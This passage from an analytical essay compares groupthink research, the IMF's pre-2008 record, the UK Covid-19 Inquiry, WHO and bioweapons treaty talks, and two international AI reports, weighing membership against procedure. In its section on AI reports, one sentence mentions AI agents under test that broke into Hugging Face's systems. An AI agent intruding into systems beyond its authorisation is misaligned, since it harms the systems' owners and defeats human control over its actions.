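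Similar backgrounds are therefore only one of several causes in Janis's account, and his best-known comparison points to another, the procedure a group follows. Many of the advisers who supported the Bay of Pigs invasion also advised President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Janis considered a model of good decision-making. By then, Kennedy had changed the procedure. He told his advisers to question everything, brought in outside experts and stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two cases, and the second ended well partly through luck. For example, the advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons.

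### Tests on American foreign policy

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They read historical accounts of each crisis and counted how many of seven decision-making defects appeared, such as surveying too few options or neglecting the risks of the preferred one. Outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. With only 19 cases, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual test of significance, so only strong relationships can be detected. Studies this small also tend to exaggerate the relationships they detect.

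Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that the accounts Herek and colleagues had used seemed incomplete, given new evidence on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises. He also questioned their criteria for a good process. Herek and colleagues responded the same year in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Incomplete sources would add random error to the ratings, but they would create a false link between ratings and outcomes only if the gaps differed between successes and failures.

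Hindsight could produce that difference, because historians know how each crisis ended. After a failure, they search for ignored warnings, and former officials are keen to recall their private doubts. Few people search for ignored warnings after a success. A researcher who reads these accounts will find more defects in the decision-making that led to failures, even if the meetings were equally good. Asking separate experts to rate the outcomes does not remove this bias, because it is already in the histories.

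The psychologist Philip Tetlock partly avoided this problem in 1979 by analysing what leaders had said in public at the time of five decisions. In the three that Janis blamed on groupthink, leaders described the issues more simply and praised their own side more than in the two he admired. The theory predicts that they would also stereotype their opponents more, but they did not. However, Janis knew the outcomes when he sorted the decisions into the two groups.

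In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues re-examined the historical cases using a "Q-sort", in which raters arrange a fixed set of statements according to how well each describes a group. Faults in how the groups were organised predicted groupthink, but cohesion, the starting point of the theory, did not. Two cases fit the theory particularly poorly. Policy-makers showed far more signs of vigilance than of groupthink before the 1975 operation to free the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. But the Iran mission failed completely, and about as many Americans died in the *Mayaguez* operation as there were crew to save.

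In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), the political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow re-examined the 19 crises to find out what produced the defects. They identified five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. Similarity of background was not among them, but this is only weak evidence against varied membership. Presidents' senior advisers in those decades were nearly all white men, so their backgrounds varied too little for the study to measure the effect.

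*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. Schafer and Crichlow coded the decision process from case studies, and 21 foreign-policy experts rated the outcomes. The situation a group faced made very little difference. The group's structure and how it handled information were both significantly related to how well the decision served national interests and to the level of conflict afterwards. Their book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 cases under nine administrations. This is reasonable evidence that good process and good results are associated, although hindsight could still bias coding based on later accounts.

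The complete theory has much less support. *Alive and well after 25 years*, a 1998 review by the psychologist James Esser, notes that hundreds of publications cite groupthink but only tens report tests of it. It also describes an earlier review in which most studies partially supported the theory. By 2011, according to Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, researchers had still adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

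### Why the IMF missed the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the world economy and is supposed to warn its members of threats to it. Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) examined its record from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, written for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office. They used internal documents and interviews with staff, board members and national officials, and found few clear warnings. The Fund had largely endorsed the financial practices of the United States and Britain, and its main message was still optimistic in April 2007, a few months before the turmoil began. Its regular *Global Financial Stability Report* had mentioned some of the dangers, but only in general terms and next to a reassuring forecast.

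The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office partly blamed groupthink for the Fund's failure to identify the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. It described the staff as "a cohesive group of macroeconomists" who believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. Their preferred models represented money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way. The evaluation gives no figures on where the staff trained, and it says that economists outside the Fund shared some of the same gaps in knowledge.

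Staff also deferred to the governments they were supposed to assess. They were uncomfortable challenging American and British officials, who had better data and many highly qualified economists. They were more willing to give hard-hitting analysis to smaller economies. Some thought they could not speak frankly to the largest shareholders because "you're owned by these governments". Several senior people said that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out wrong.

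Hiring people with different training would not remove those incentives, because a historian or a former banker who wanted promotion would have the same reasons to keep quiet. The Fund already employed financial specialists, but its macroeconomists undervalued their skills. In one survey, almost half of the respondents in departments covering individual countries seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. So some of the missing knowledge was inside the organisation but did not reach the people writing about the United States and Britain.

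In their official response (IMF 2011), the staff accepted that they had failed to warn but doubted that groupthink was the explanation. They wrote that groupthink "is as much a description as an explanation". They said they had arguably considered contrary views and wrongly judged the mainstream evidence to be stronger, and that they had lacked data on where the risks lay. The evaluators did not accept the lack of data as an excuse, because staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had. The staff have a point about groupthink, because weighing an unpopular argument and mistakenly rejecting it looks the same from outside as suppressing it. Lamdany and colleagues themselves write that they had the benefit of hindsight and that the weight they gave each cause was subjective.

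### Narrow advice before Covid-19

The *UK Covid 19 Inquiry Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found a similar mistaken consensus in the UK. The Cabinet Office, the health department and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic. They had in effect planned only for influenza, assuming those plans would work for any pandemic, and had not considered in advance how well measures such as social distancing would work. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, had planned for only a few hundred cases.

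Scientists advised ministers on how to protect life, but no institution combined this with advice on the economy, schools or social welfare. Many scientific committees existed, each with a limited remit. One dealt only with respiratory viruses and did not advise on hypothetical new ones, another dealt only with diseases that pass between animals and people, and a third advised on dangerous pathogens but did not scan for future threats. A member of the respiratory virus committee said she had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing what hers was not. Committees also tended to wait for questions from officials. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he would have been very surprised if a committee had raised the idea of a lockdown outside an emergency without a request from a senior politician.

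At least nine witnesses to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed groupthink, including Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron. Two rejected the idea: Jenny Harries, who ran the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert witness on public health structures. The Inquiry concluded that groupthink at least partly caused the failures, because either nobody had thought about these issues or nobody had persuaded enough colleagues to act.

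The Inquiry uses "groupthink" much more loosely than Janis did, to mean a tendency to think about the same things in the same way. That makes variety the remedy almost by definition. Janis's theory is about groups that suppress doubts, so it does not apply if the problem never occurred to anyone. Groupthink is also a convenient diagnosis for former ministers because it spreads the blame, but the Inquiry held the leaders of the responsible organisations principally at fault.

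The Inquiry recommended that each of the four governments use "red teams", groups from outside government that look for flaws in plans and in the advice behind them. It said these teams should include both experts and people who know little about the topic but are good at critical thinking. It also recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported that the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called this body the most important of her ten recommendations.

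The British government has declined to create that body. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny to reduce the risk of groupthink, but proposed panels of experts instead. The panels would start work in April 2026, each with a chair from outside government, and the government would publish their conclusions unless security prevented it. It also planned a red-team pilot for autumn 2025 and a broader service by autumn 2026. The panels are less independent than a statutory body would be, because they examine the Cabinet Office's preparations and the Cabinet Office instructs the academy that convenes them.

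The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, published in November 2025, examined decisions made during the pandemic. According to the Institute for Government, the report criticised the Covid Taskforce, the core team that supported ministers, for lacking diverse thinking and being closed to outside voices. The report also recommended a register of scientific experts, refreshed through open calls for applicants. The UK Government (2026) replied that it already had a register and would revise its selection process during 2026 to bring in more disciplines, institutions and backgrounds. It made open calls a longer-term ambition, partly because assessing many applicants takes resources and the register has to be small enough to use in a crisis.

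### Successful bodies may be just as uniform

Neither of these inquiries shows that uniform bodies fail more often than varied ones. If 80 of 100 bodies were uniform and 20 were varied, and a tenth of each kind failed, eight of the ten failures would be uniform bodies. An investigator who studied only those ten might well blame uniform thinking, although 72 of the 90 successful bodies would also be uniform. Even if the varied bodies failed twice as often as the uniform ones, two thirds of the failures would be uniform bodies.

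The IMF's staff defended themselves with a similar argument. They pointed out that the vast majority of financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, also failed to foresee the crisis, and that the people the evaluation praised for foreseeing it were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities. The first point counts against the idea that variety would have been enough. The second proves little, because if most people who write about the world economy have such doctorates, most of those who are right about it will too. Neither point shows how a varied group would have done if its members had worked through the evidence together.

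The Fund's Executive Board is a better comparison because it endorsed the Fund's official assessments and its 24 directors represented every member country. Some directors asked the Fund to include rich countries in its regular exercise for spotting vulnerable economies, but the Fund did not do so until after the crisis. A board of many nationalities thus contained some useful dissent but still approved the optimistic message.

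Outsiders shared the British mistake. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries' readiness for epidemics, placed the United Kingdom second overall and first for rapid response. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own governments, which could have planned differently, but between emergencies they relied on the same scientific advice as London, so they shared a source of error, as banks did under the Basel rules.

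A fair test of whether uniform thinking causes failures has to include successes. *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) compared the top teams of seven large American companies in good periods and bad ones. Failing teams resembled Janis's description of groupthink more closely, but successful teams also showed some signs of it, and failing teams showed some signs of vigilance. For pandemics, researchers could ask whether the countries that contained Covid-19 early had more varied advisers than Britain. South Korea and Taiwan may instead have benefited from their recent experience with outbreaks of related coronaviruses.

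### More varied members or organised disagreement

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which people who favour different options argue for them in front of the leader, who then decides. George thought disagreement among the advisers was not enough to make this work. They also need roughly equal influence, information, staff and skill in argument, the leader has to take part, and there must be time for a proper debate. A "custodian", such as the president's national security adviser, ensures these conditions are met, strengthens the weaker side and finds an advocate for any serious option that lacks one. The custodian should not promote their own policy.

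At the IMF, multiple advocacy would have given a financial specialist the same standing as the macroeconomist responsible for the United States. It would have helped British pandemic planners less, because it depends on somebody favouring each option, and hardly anybody was arguing for large-scale preparations against a coronavirus. A custodian would have had to notice that this option was missing.

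An easier method is to assign one member to argue against the group's favourite plan. This requires no new members, and dissent is less likely to ruin the critic's career when it is an assigned duty. But colleagues know that the critic is objecting because someone told them to. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than people who faced an assigned one. This is a reason to include members who actually hold different views.

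Red teams address the career problem by using people whose promotion does not depend on those they criticise. They still need freedom to choose what they examine. Britain already had "challenge groups" for its national risk assessments, but the Inquiry heard that the one on behavioural science had a narrow remit and that its members had little say in its work. Outsiders can also be useful because they have not grown used to a plan. In a 2016 exercise simulating an influenza pandemic, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive-care bed in the country. Hunt, who was not an expert, refused, and officials wrote new protocols for such decisions.

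The IMF Independent Evaluation Office recommended that the Fund hire more people with experience in financial markets and policymaking. It also recommended changing the Fund's procedures by inviting outside analysts to present dissenting views to the board, having a risk unit report directly to management, and recording minority opinions in summaries of board meetings. Staff warned that pressure to emphasise risks could lead to routine lists of dangers and more false alarms, which governments would learn to ignore.

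Current evidence supports changing a group's procedure more than changing its membership. The studies of presidents link impartial leadership and methodical work to fewer errors, and the IMF failed to use specialists it already had. No study of comparable quality shows that changing the mix of members would have prevented a failure of this kind. But a procedure can only bring out doubts that members are able to have, and the British planners may not have had them. A body can find out which problem it has by asking members to write down their doubts privately before they meet. If the written doubts never come up in the discussion, it needs to change how it runs its meetings, and if members write down hardly any, it needs to bring in other people. The evaluation office suggested a similar check for the first problem, in which an independent consultant would regularly survey IMF staff on whether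 they feel able to challenge the Fund's views.

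## Does inclusion cost speed and coherence?

A body with varied members may notice more dangers but take too long to respond to them, or agree on a response too vague to help. Stevenson concedes that inclusion causes delay, and Naím argues for small groups of states largely for that reason. Delay and vagueness are easier to study than the quality of judgement, because researchers can look up when organisations made their decisions and read what treaties require.

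### Decisions by thirty organisations

*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) counts the decisions that 30 organisations made between 1980 and 2011. The researchers chose the organisations by stratified random sampling, and half are global and half regional. The count includes every resolution, declaration or other decision by each organisation's main body of member states, such as WHO's annual assembly or the UN Security Council.

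Sommerer and colleagues compared the number of decisions each organisation adopted with its own past output, because raw totals would mostly reflect what each organisation is for. The European Union (EU), for example, adopts hundreds of decisions a year, and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. A short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and a long-term index compares it with all earlier years. Both use logarithms, which dampen extreme years, and the short-term index equals 1 when output has not changed.

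Organisations produced more in the long run after they increased "pooling", which means replacing each state's veto with some form of majority voting. At a pooling score of 0, any state can block any decision, and at higher scores blocking takes a larger coalition. A rise from 0.12 to 0.37, the range covering the middle half of the scores, went with a rise of 0.14 in the long-term output index. The result held up in most checks, but it was not statistically significant without controls for worldwide shocks or for permanent differences between organisations.

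Neither the number of member states nor differences in what they wanted had a significant effect on output in the main analysis. Sommerer and colleagues inferred those differences from how similarly the states voted in the UN General Assembly. These results are the most direct evidence against the idea that inclusion causes deadlock, but the long-term estimate for membership is imprecise. Within its margin of error, ten extra members might lower the index by as much as about 0.08 or raise it by as much as about 0.04. A fall of 0.08 would cancel more than half of the gain from pooling. Some alternative versions of the analysis did find significant effects, some positive and some negative.

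The study compares each organisation with itself over time, so its estimate comes only from organisations whose membership changed. It cannot show whether a body founded with 190 members would be slower than one founded with ten.

Sommerer and colleagues also studied access for non-state actors such as scientists, companies and campaign groups, which may observe meetings, speak at them or occasionally vote. Access had no consistent effect by itself. Moving from limited to extensive access was associated with a rise of 0.24 in the long-term index at the highest level of pooling, but a fall of 0.17 at the lowest. The estimates imply that access starts to help at a pooling score of about 0.28, close to the EU's score after its 2009 reforms. A likely reason is that outsiders bring information and proposals, but any single state can block those proposals under a consensus rule. The Andean Community's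 output, for example, fell after it gave outsiders more access in 1997, then recovered after it expanded majority voting in 2000. Consulting outsiders, as Stevenson recommends, may therefore achieve little where every government has a veto.

Sommerer and colleagues found that giving formal powers to independent officials or courts was associated with fewer decisions. They suggest that governments may spend time supervising the officials they have empowered. This does not necessarily conflict with Lall's finding that more independent organisations performed better, because Lall measured how much freedom organisations had in practice and how well they did their work, rather than their powers on paper and the number of decisions they made.

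### What a count of decisions leaves out

An institution can make many decisions without making good ones. In May 2025 WHO's assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, and in May 2026 it decided to keep negotiating the part that must be finished before the agreement can take effect. Each counts as one decision, although only the first was an achievement. Protection against a catastrophe may depend on a few such achievements. One working inspection system would protect people from biological weapons better than ten resolutions expressing concern about them.

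Sommerer and colleagues accept that output is only one part of performance, and that an organisation might adopt fewer decisions because each one does more. They defend their measure with examples where output rose or fell with cooperation, such as the World Trade Organization, whose output declined during two decades of discord. But majority voting could also increase output by producing decisions that the losing states ignore, and this would count as an improvement on their measure.

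Studies of the EU instead measure how long laws take to pass. Jonathan Golub found that majority voting sped up lawmaking, while giving more power to the European Parliament slowed it down. Robin Hertz and Dirk Leuffen found that lawmaking slowed between 1976 and 2006 as the union took in more members. Sommerer and colleagues also cite a study by Rasmussen and Toshkov, which found that consulting outside groups lengthened the process. Inclusion therefore seems to slow EU lawmaking. This need not conflict with the results for 30 organisations, because the EU passes so many laws that researchers can detect small delays, and a delayed law still counts as output once it passes.

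### Response times in a crisis

A few extra months may matter little for a law on packaging but a great deal in a war or an epidemic. For the book *Time to React*, the political scientist Heidi Hardt collected response times for 61 peace operations that four regional organisations launched between 1991 and 2009, and interviewed 50 of their ambassadors. She measured the time from the host government's or the UN's request for help to the start of the operation on the ground, according to The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*. The African Union took 3.8 months on average and the EU 6, with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Organization of American States in between.

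By 2009 the African Union had about twice as many members as the EU, and far less money. Hardt attributes the AU's speed to informal habits. Its ambassadors settled differences in corridors and over dinner, and many of them considered each other friends. EU ambassadors, by contrast, sat through many formal meetings. Friendship could also prevent a veto. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Serbia threatened to end the OSCE's mission there. Serbia's ambassador had become friends with other female ambassadors at a regular lunch, and she persuaded her government to let the mission continue.

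However, since 2004 the African Union has authorised missions through a Peace and Security Council of 15 members, whereas every EU member state has a seat on the equivalent EU committee. At least in the later years, then, the African Union was deciding in a smaller group than the EU, despite having more members. The Global Observatory's reviewer also points out that Hardt did not account for the type of mission, even though ambassadors can approve a few civilian advisers more easily than an armed force. A battalion that arrives quickly without enough rifles may also be worse than one that arrives later and can do the job.

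*Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2025) proposes a finer metric based on the time an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. The metric also covers how precise and binding those measures are, so that a vague statement does not count as a quick response. The article tries out the method on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

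The 2014 Ebola outbreak shows why each stage of a decision should be timed separately. WHO publicly reported Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later. Its committee of outside experts first met on 6 August and was unanimous by the next day, so disagreement among the experts caused almost none of the delay. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. A smaller or more uniform committee would not have changed those concerns.

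Many organisations have since tried to save time with "rapid response mechanisms", standing procedures for assessing a crisis and releasing help. Eijking's *Time frames* traces their spread since the end of the Cold War and examines those of WHO and the World Food Programme closely. WHO can release money within 24 hours of classifying an event as an emergency. Such mechanisms save time by relying on fixed procedures and large, uniform datasets. They also draw on in-house experts, because finding and briefing outsiders takes too long.

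Eijking warns that this leaves less opportunity for anyone to challenge an assessment, so overconfidence and blind spots may go unnoticed. Here an organisation does give up variety to gain time, although Eijking does not test whether the faster assessments are less accurate. Organisations could avoid some of this loss of variety by recruiting varied people before a crisis. If outside experts on a list had already declared their interests and learned the procedures, organisations could consult them nearly as quickly as in-house staff. The British government's register of scientific experts could serve this purpose if it becomes as varied as the government intends.

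### Many members or demanding terms

Treaties can become weaker, as well as slower to agree, when more countries take part. Suppose that five countries with equal emissions would accept cuts of at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent, and that a treaty must require the same cut from every member. If all five join, the treaty can require only 10 per cent, which cuts emissions by a total of half of one country's emissions. If only the three most willing countries join, it can require 30 per cent, and the total rises to nine tenths of one country's emissions.

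In a 1998 article, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued from a mathematical model that the keenest states should start alone and admit others as they become willing to do more. They expected this to lead to deeper cooperation than an agreement open to everyone from the start. Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on every member having the same obligation. If each of the five countries makes the largest cut it will accept, the cuts add up to one and a half times one country's emissions, and no country has to be left out.

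In a 2013 study, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues looked for the trade-off in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Countries were less likely to join treaties with very specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement did not deter them. They were more likely to join if a treaty offered assistance or a way of settling disputes. This fits the history of the ozone treaty, which China and India joined in return for money and votes while its requirements became stricter. But negotiators may include enforcement mainly where they expect little resistance, in which case the study would understate how much it deters countries from joining.

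Setting different obligations for different countries works less well for laboratory safety than for emissions. If five countries run laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, it may be safer for all five to meet a modest standard than for three to meet a strict one while the other two meet none.

### Consensus and caution in climate science

Scientific assessments can also lose substance when many people have to agree on them. Hundreds of scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and its member governments approve the summaries line by line. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that seeking consensus had led the IPCC to neglect unlikely but very damaging outcomes. The IPCC's report that year projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range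 left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because there was no accepted way to estimate it.

Agreement among experts can exclude extreme estimates almost automatically. If three experts think the sea might rise by 20 to 60, 30 to 100 and 40 to 200 centimetres, the only range that all three accept is 40 to 60. But a city planning flood defences also needs to know that two of the three think a rise of 100 centimetres is possible.

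Keynyn Brysse, Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to underestimate changes such as sea level rise and the loss of Arctic ice. They thought this was because scientists value restraint professionally and would rather understate a danger than exaggerate it, so they err "on the side of least drama". If they are right, the caution comes from values that most participants share. A small panel of scientists with the same training might then be just as cautious, and more varied members might reduce the bias.

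The IPCC has also overstated a risk. Its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it later withdrew. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 earlier projections of global temperature, including some from the IPCC. Fourteen were consistent with what happened, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences. The case that the IPCC is too cautious is therefore stronger for ice and sea level than for temperature.

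Groups that decide by consensus can still report extreme possibilities if participants agree to report what they disagree about. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of up to about a metre by 2100, but added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Governments approved that sentence by consensus. The 2021 range came 14 years after the 2007 one, but much of that time went into research on ice sheets.

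### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states spent more than three years negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. When it reached a committee of the World Health Assembly on 19 May 2025, Slovakia called for a vote, according to Devex's *Landmark pandemic treaty adopted despite pushback by some countries*. The committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland, as IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* reports. The assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. A single dissatisfied government could therefore force a vote but not block the agreement.

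The countries had reached this point partly by postponing the hardest question. An annex still has to settle how they will share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what they will receive from companies that use these to make vaccines, treatments and tests. WHO (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready. Meanwhile, the agreement's most concrete promises have no force, including one that would require manufacturers in a pandemic to donate at least 10 per cent of these products and reserve another 10 per cent for WHO at cost.

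Negotiators have worked on the annex since July 2025. On 22 May 2026 the assembly gave them another year, and in July they compared two proposals, described in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). The African countries' proposal would let countries keep control of the samples and raw data they provide, and companies would get access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several routes of access. Both include binding contracts and a way to trace samples, but they differ over where the data should be held and when a company's obligations should begin.

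A meeting in September ended without consensus. Some delegates said there was no reason to rush because so much was at stake (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November, with member states again committing to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

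The number of countries explains little of this deadlock. By December 2025 more than 80 developing countries had agreed among themselves on draft contracts, so a large and varied group can agree on a detailed position. Their dispute is mainly with the EU and is partly about money and trust, so a single African country and a single European one might have had the same argument. During the Covid-19 pandemic, poorer countries shared samples quickly but were the last to get vaccines, and they now want binding promises before they hand anything over. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that heavy obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow that research and encourage companies to avoid the system.

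Outlook matters too. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Americo Zampetti, the EU's chief negotiator, called the annex "ideologically driven". Zampetti is a party to the dispute, and the other side gives practical reasons for its position. At the November talks, Pakistan, speaking for countries of the eastern Mediterranean region, argued that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also quotes Indonesia's objection that no country wants its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

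Voting would probably change the form of the delay rather than end it, because the developing countries and the EU need each other to take part. WHO's assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but the treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. If the developing countries outvoted the EU, the system might lose countries whose companies make many of the vaccines. If the EU won, countries where new diseases emerge might not share their samples.

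### Biological weapons talks under a consensus rule

The Biological Weapons Convention is a clearer example of delay caused by a veto. Its members decide by consensus, and they have never agreed on a way to check that countries obey it. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections and other measures after more than six years of negotiations. It argued that the measures would fail to catch cheats and would expose defence research and trade secrets. The talks collapsed, although many other governments had been willing to continue. Some of those governments may also have had doubts, but they did not have to reveal them once the United States had objected.

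A working group is now trying again, with a wider agenda that includes verification, national laws, help for victims of an attack and a mechanism for reviewing new science. It must report to a conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session the group had only five days of negotiation left. When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

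The transfer of biological materials and technology is one of the most disputed subjects. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help make a weapon. This resembles the quarrel over pathogen samples, but under the consensus rule it can also block agreement on other subjects. A state with no objection to a scientific review can still withhold its agreement until it gets what it wants on transfers.

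In August the delegations made more progress after they moved into smaller groups, particularly on the mechanism for reviewing science. This supports part of Naím's argument, but the groups had to bring their compromises back to all the members. A treaty body can therefore get some of the speed of a small group without excluding anyone from the final decision, although the veto remains.

### Two scientific reports on artificial intelligence

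An advisory panel with broad membership can still work quickly if governments do not have to approve its findings. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 and later appointed 40 experts from all regions, who serve as individuals. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments held their first global meeting on the subject, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On 21 September it published a shorter study of an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

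By comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC takes six to seven years over each round of reports and the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity takes about three. Those panels also have members from all over the world, so much of the difference in speed must come from the length of the reports and the number of reviews. The longer process gives reviewers time to find mistakes, and governments that have approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later. The UN AI panel's short studies receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and no government has committed itself to the conclusions.

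Governments disagreed about this independence when they created the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its own rules. They saved time by leaving difficult questions for later, much as WHO's members did with the annex. The resolution also could not guarantee the panel's independence from industry, since four of its 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

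A smaller group of governments had moved sooner. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers to it, but the chair and the writers had the final say over the text. They published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The smaller group's interim report came out more than a year before the General Assembly created its panel. Once the UN experts met, however, they needed only four months to produce theirs. Broad membership seems to have caused delays mainly at the start, when governments had to agree on what they were creating.

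The two reports are not fully independent checks on each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and both groups rely on much of the same research. But the UN panel covers more subjects, including agriculture, culture and child safety. The wider scope might help the panel identify dangers that a report on safety would miss, or leave less attention for the worst ones.

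| Process | Whose agreement it needs | Started | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex to the Pandemic Agreement | WHO member states, which seek consensus | July 2025 | No agreement; target of May 2027 |
| Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | All member states, by consensus | Four-year process leading to 2027 | Meeting in December; conference in 2027 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The panel's own experts | August 2025 | Preliminary report in July; first short study in September |
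| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and writers | November 2023 | Second edition published in February |

### Telling variety, vetoes and rivalry apart

These cases suggest that broad membership slows a body much more when every member has to consent to a binding rule than when experts write advice. But the tasks differed as well as the procedures, so the comparison is imperfect. A group of forty diplomats would also have needed more than four months to agree on how to share out vaccines.

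The UN Security Council allows a better comparison, because its task and size stayed the same while relations between its most powerful members changed. It has had 15 members since the 1960s, and five of them have always had a veto. As Sommerer and colleagues note, it became much more productive in the 1990s, when the great powers blocked fewer proposals after the Cold War. By 2024 rivalry had returned and output was low again. Neither change can be due to the Council's size. The veto also existed throughout, so it did the most damage when powerful members were hostile to one another.

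Excluding a rival may speed up an agreement. The United States had announced its withdrawal from WHO before the last stage of the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. According to Governing Pandemics (2025), some observers thought its absence had made other delegations more constructive. They also mentioned a greater sense of urgency and cuts in funding, so it is unclear how much the absence contributed. The absence has not been enough to produce an annex to the agreement. An agreement without the United States would also lack a country with some of the world's largest vaccine makers, so the time saved might not be worth the loss.

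Variety causes delay in a different way, because people with different training or experience need time to understand each other. The mixed juries in Sommers's experiment, for example, took longer but discussed the evidence better. This delay may be worth accepting when there is time, and a body can reduce it by letting members work together before an emergency. Extra meetings will help much less when members already understand each other but want opposite things.

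Negotiators could find out what is causing a delay by holding anonymous trial votes on each clause at every session. If nearly everyone supports a clause that still fails, a few vetoes are blocking it. If the same two blocs oppose each other session after session, they need a bargain. If support grows each time experts explain the clause, members probably needed time to understand it. Hardly any such votes are public, which is one reason outsiders often blame the number of countries for delays that have other causes.

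## How many should be able to act, and how many to block?

Vetoes hold up agreements that the world may need, but they can also stop a government or company from doing something disastrous. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) showed how approval rules trade off wrong actions (doing something harmful) against wrong inactions (failing to do something needed).

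Sah and Stiglitz imagined people who accept or reject projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if any one person approves it, while in a "hierarchy" everyone must approve. If two people each approve a project independently with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the two people disagree. The systems therefore differ only in how they treat projects with mixed reviews. The polyarchy accepts all of these, so it accepts more bad projects, whereas the hierarchy rejects them all and so rejects more good ones.

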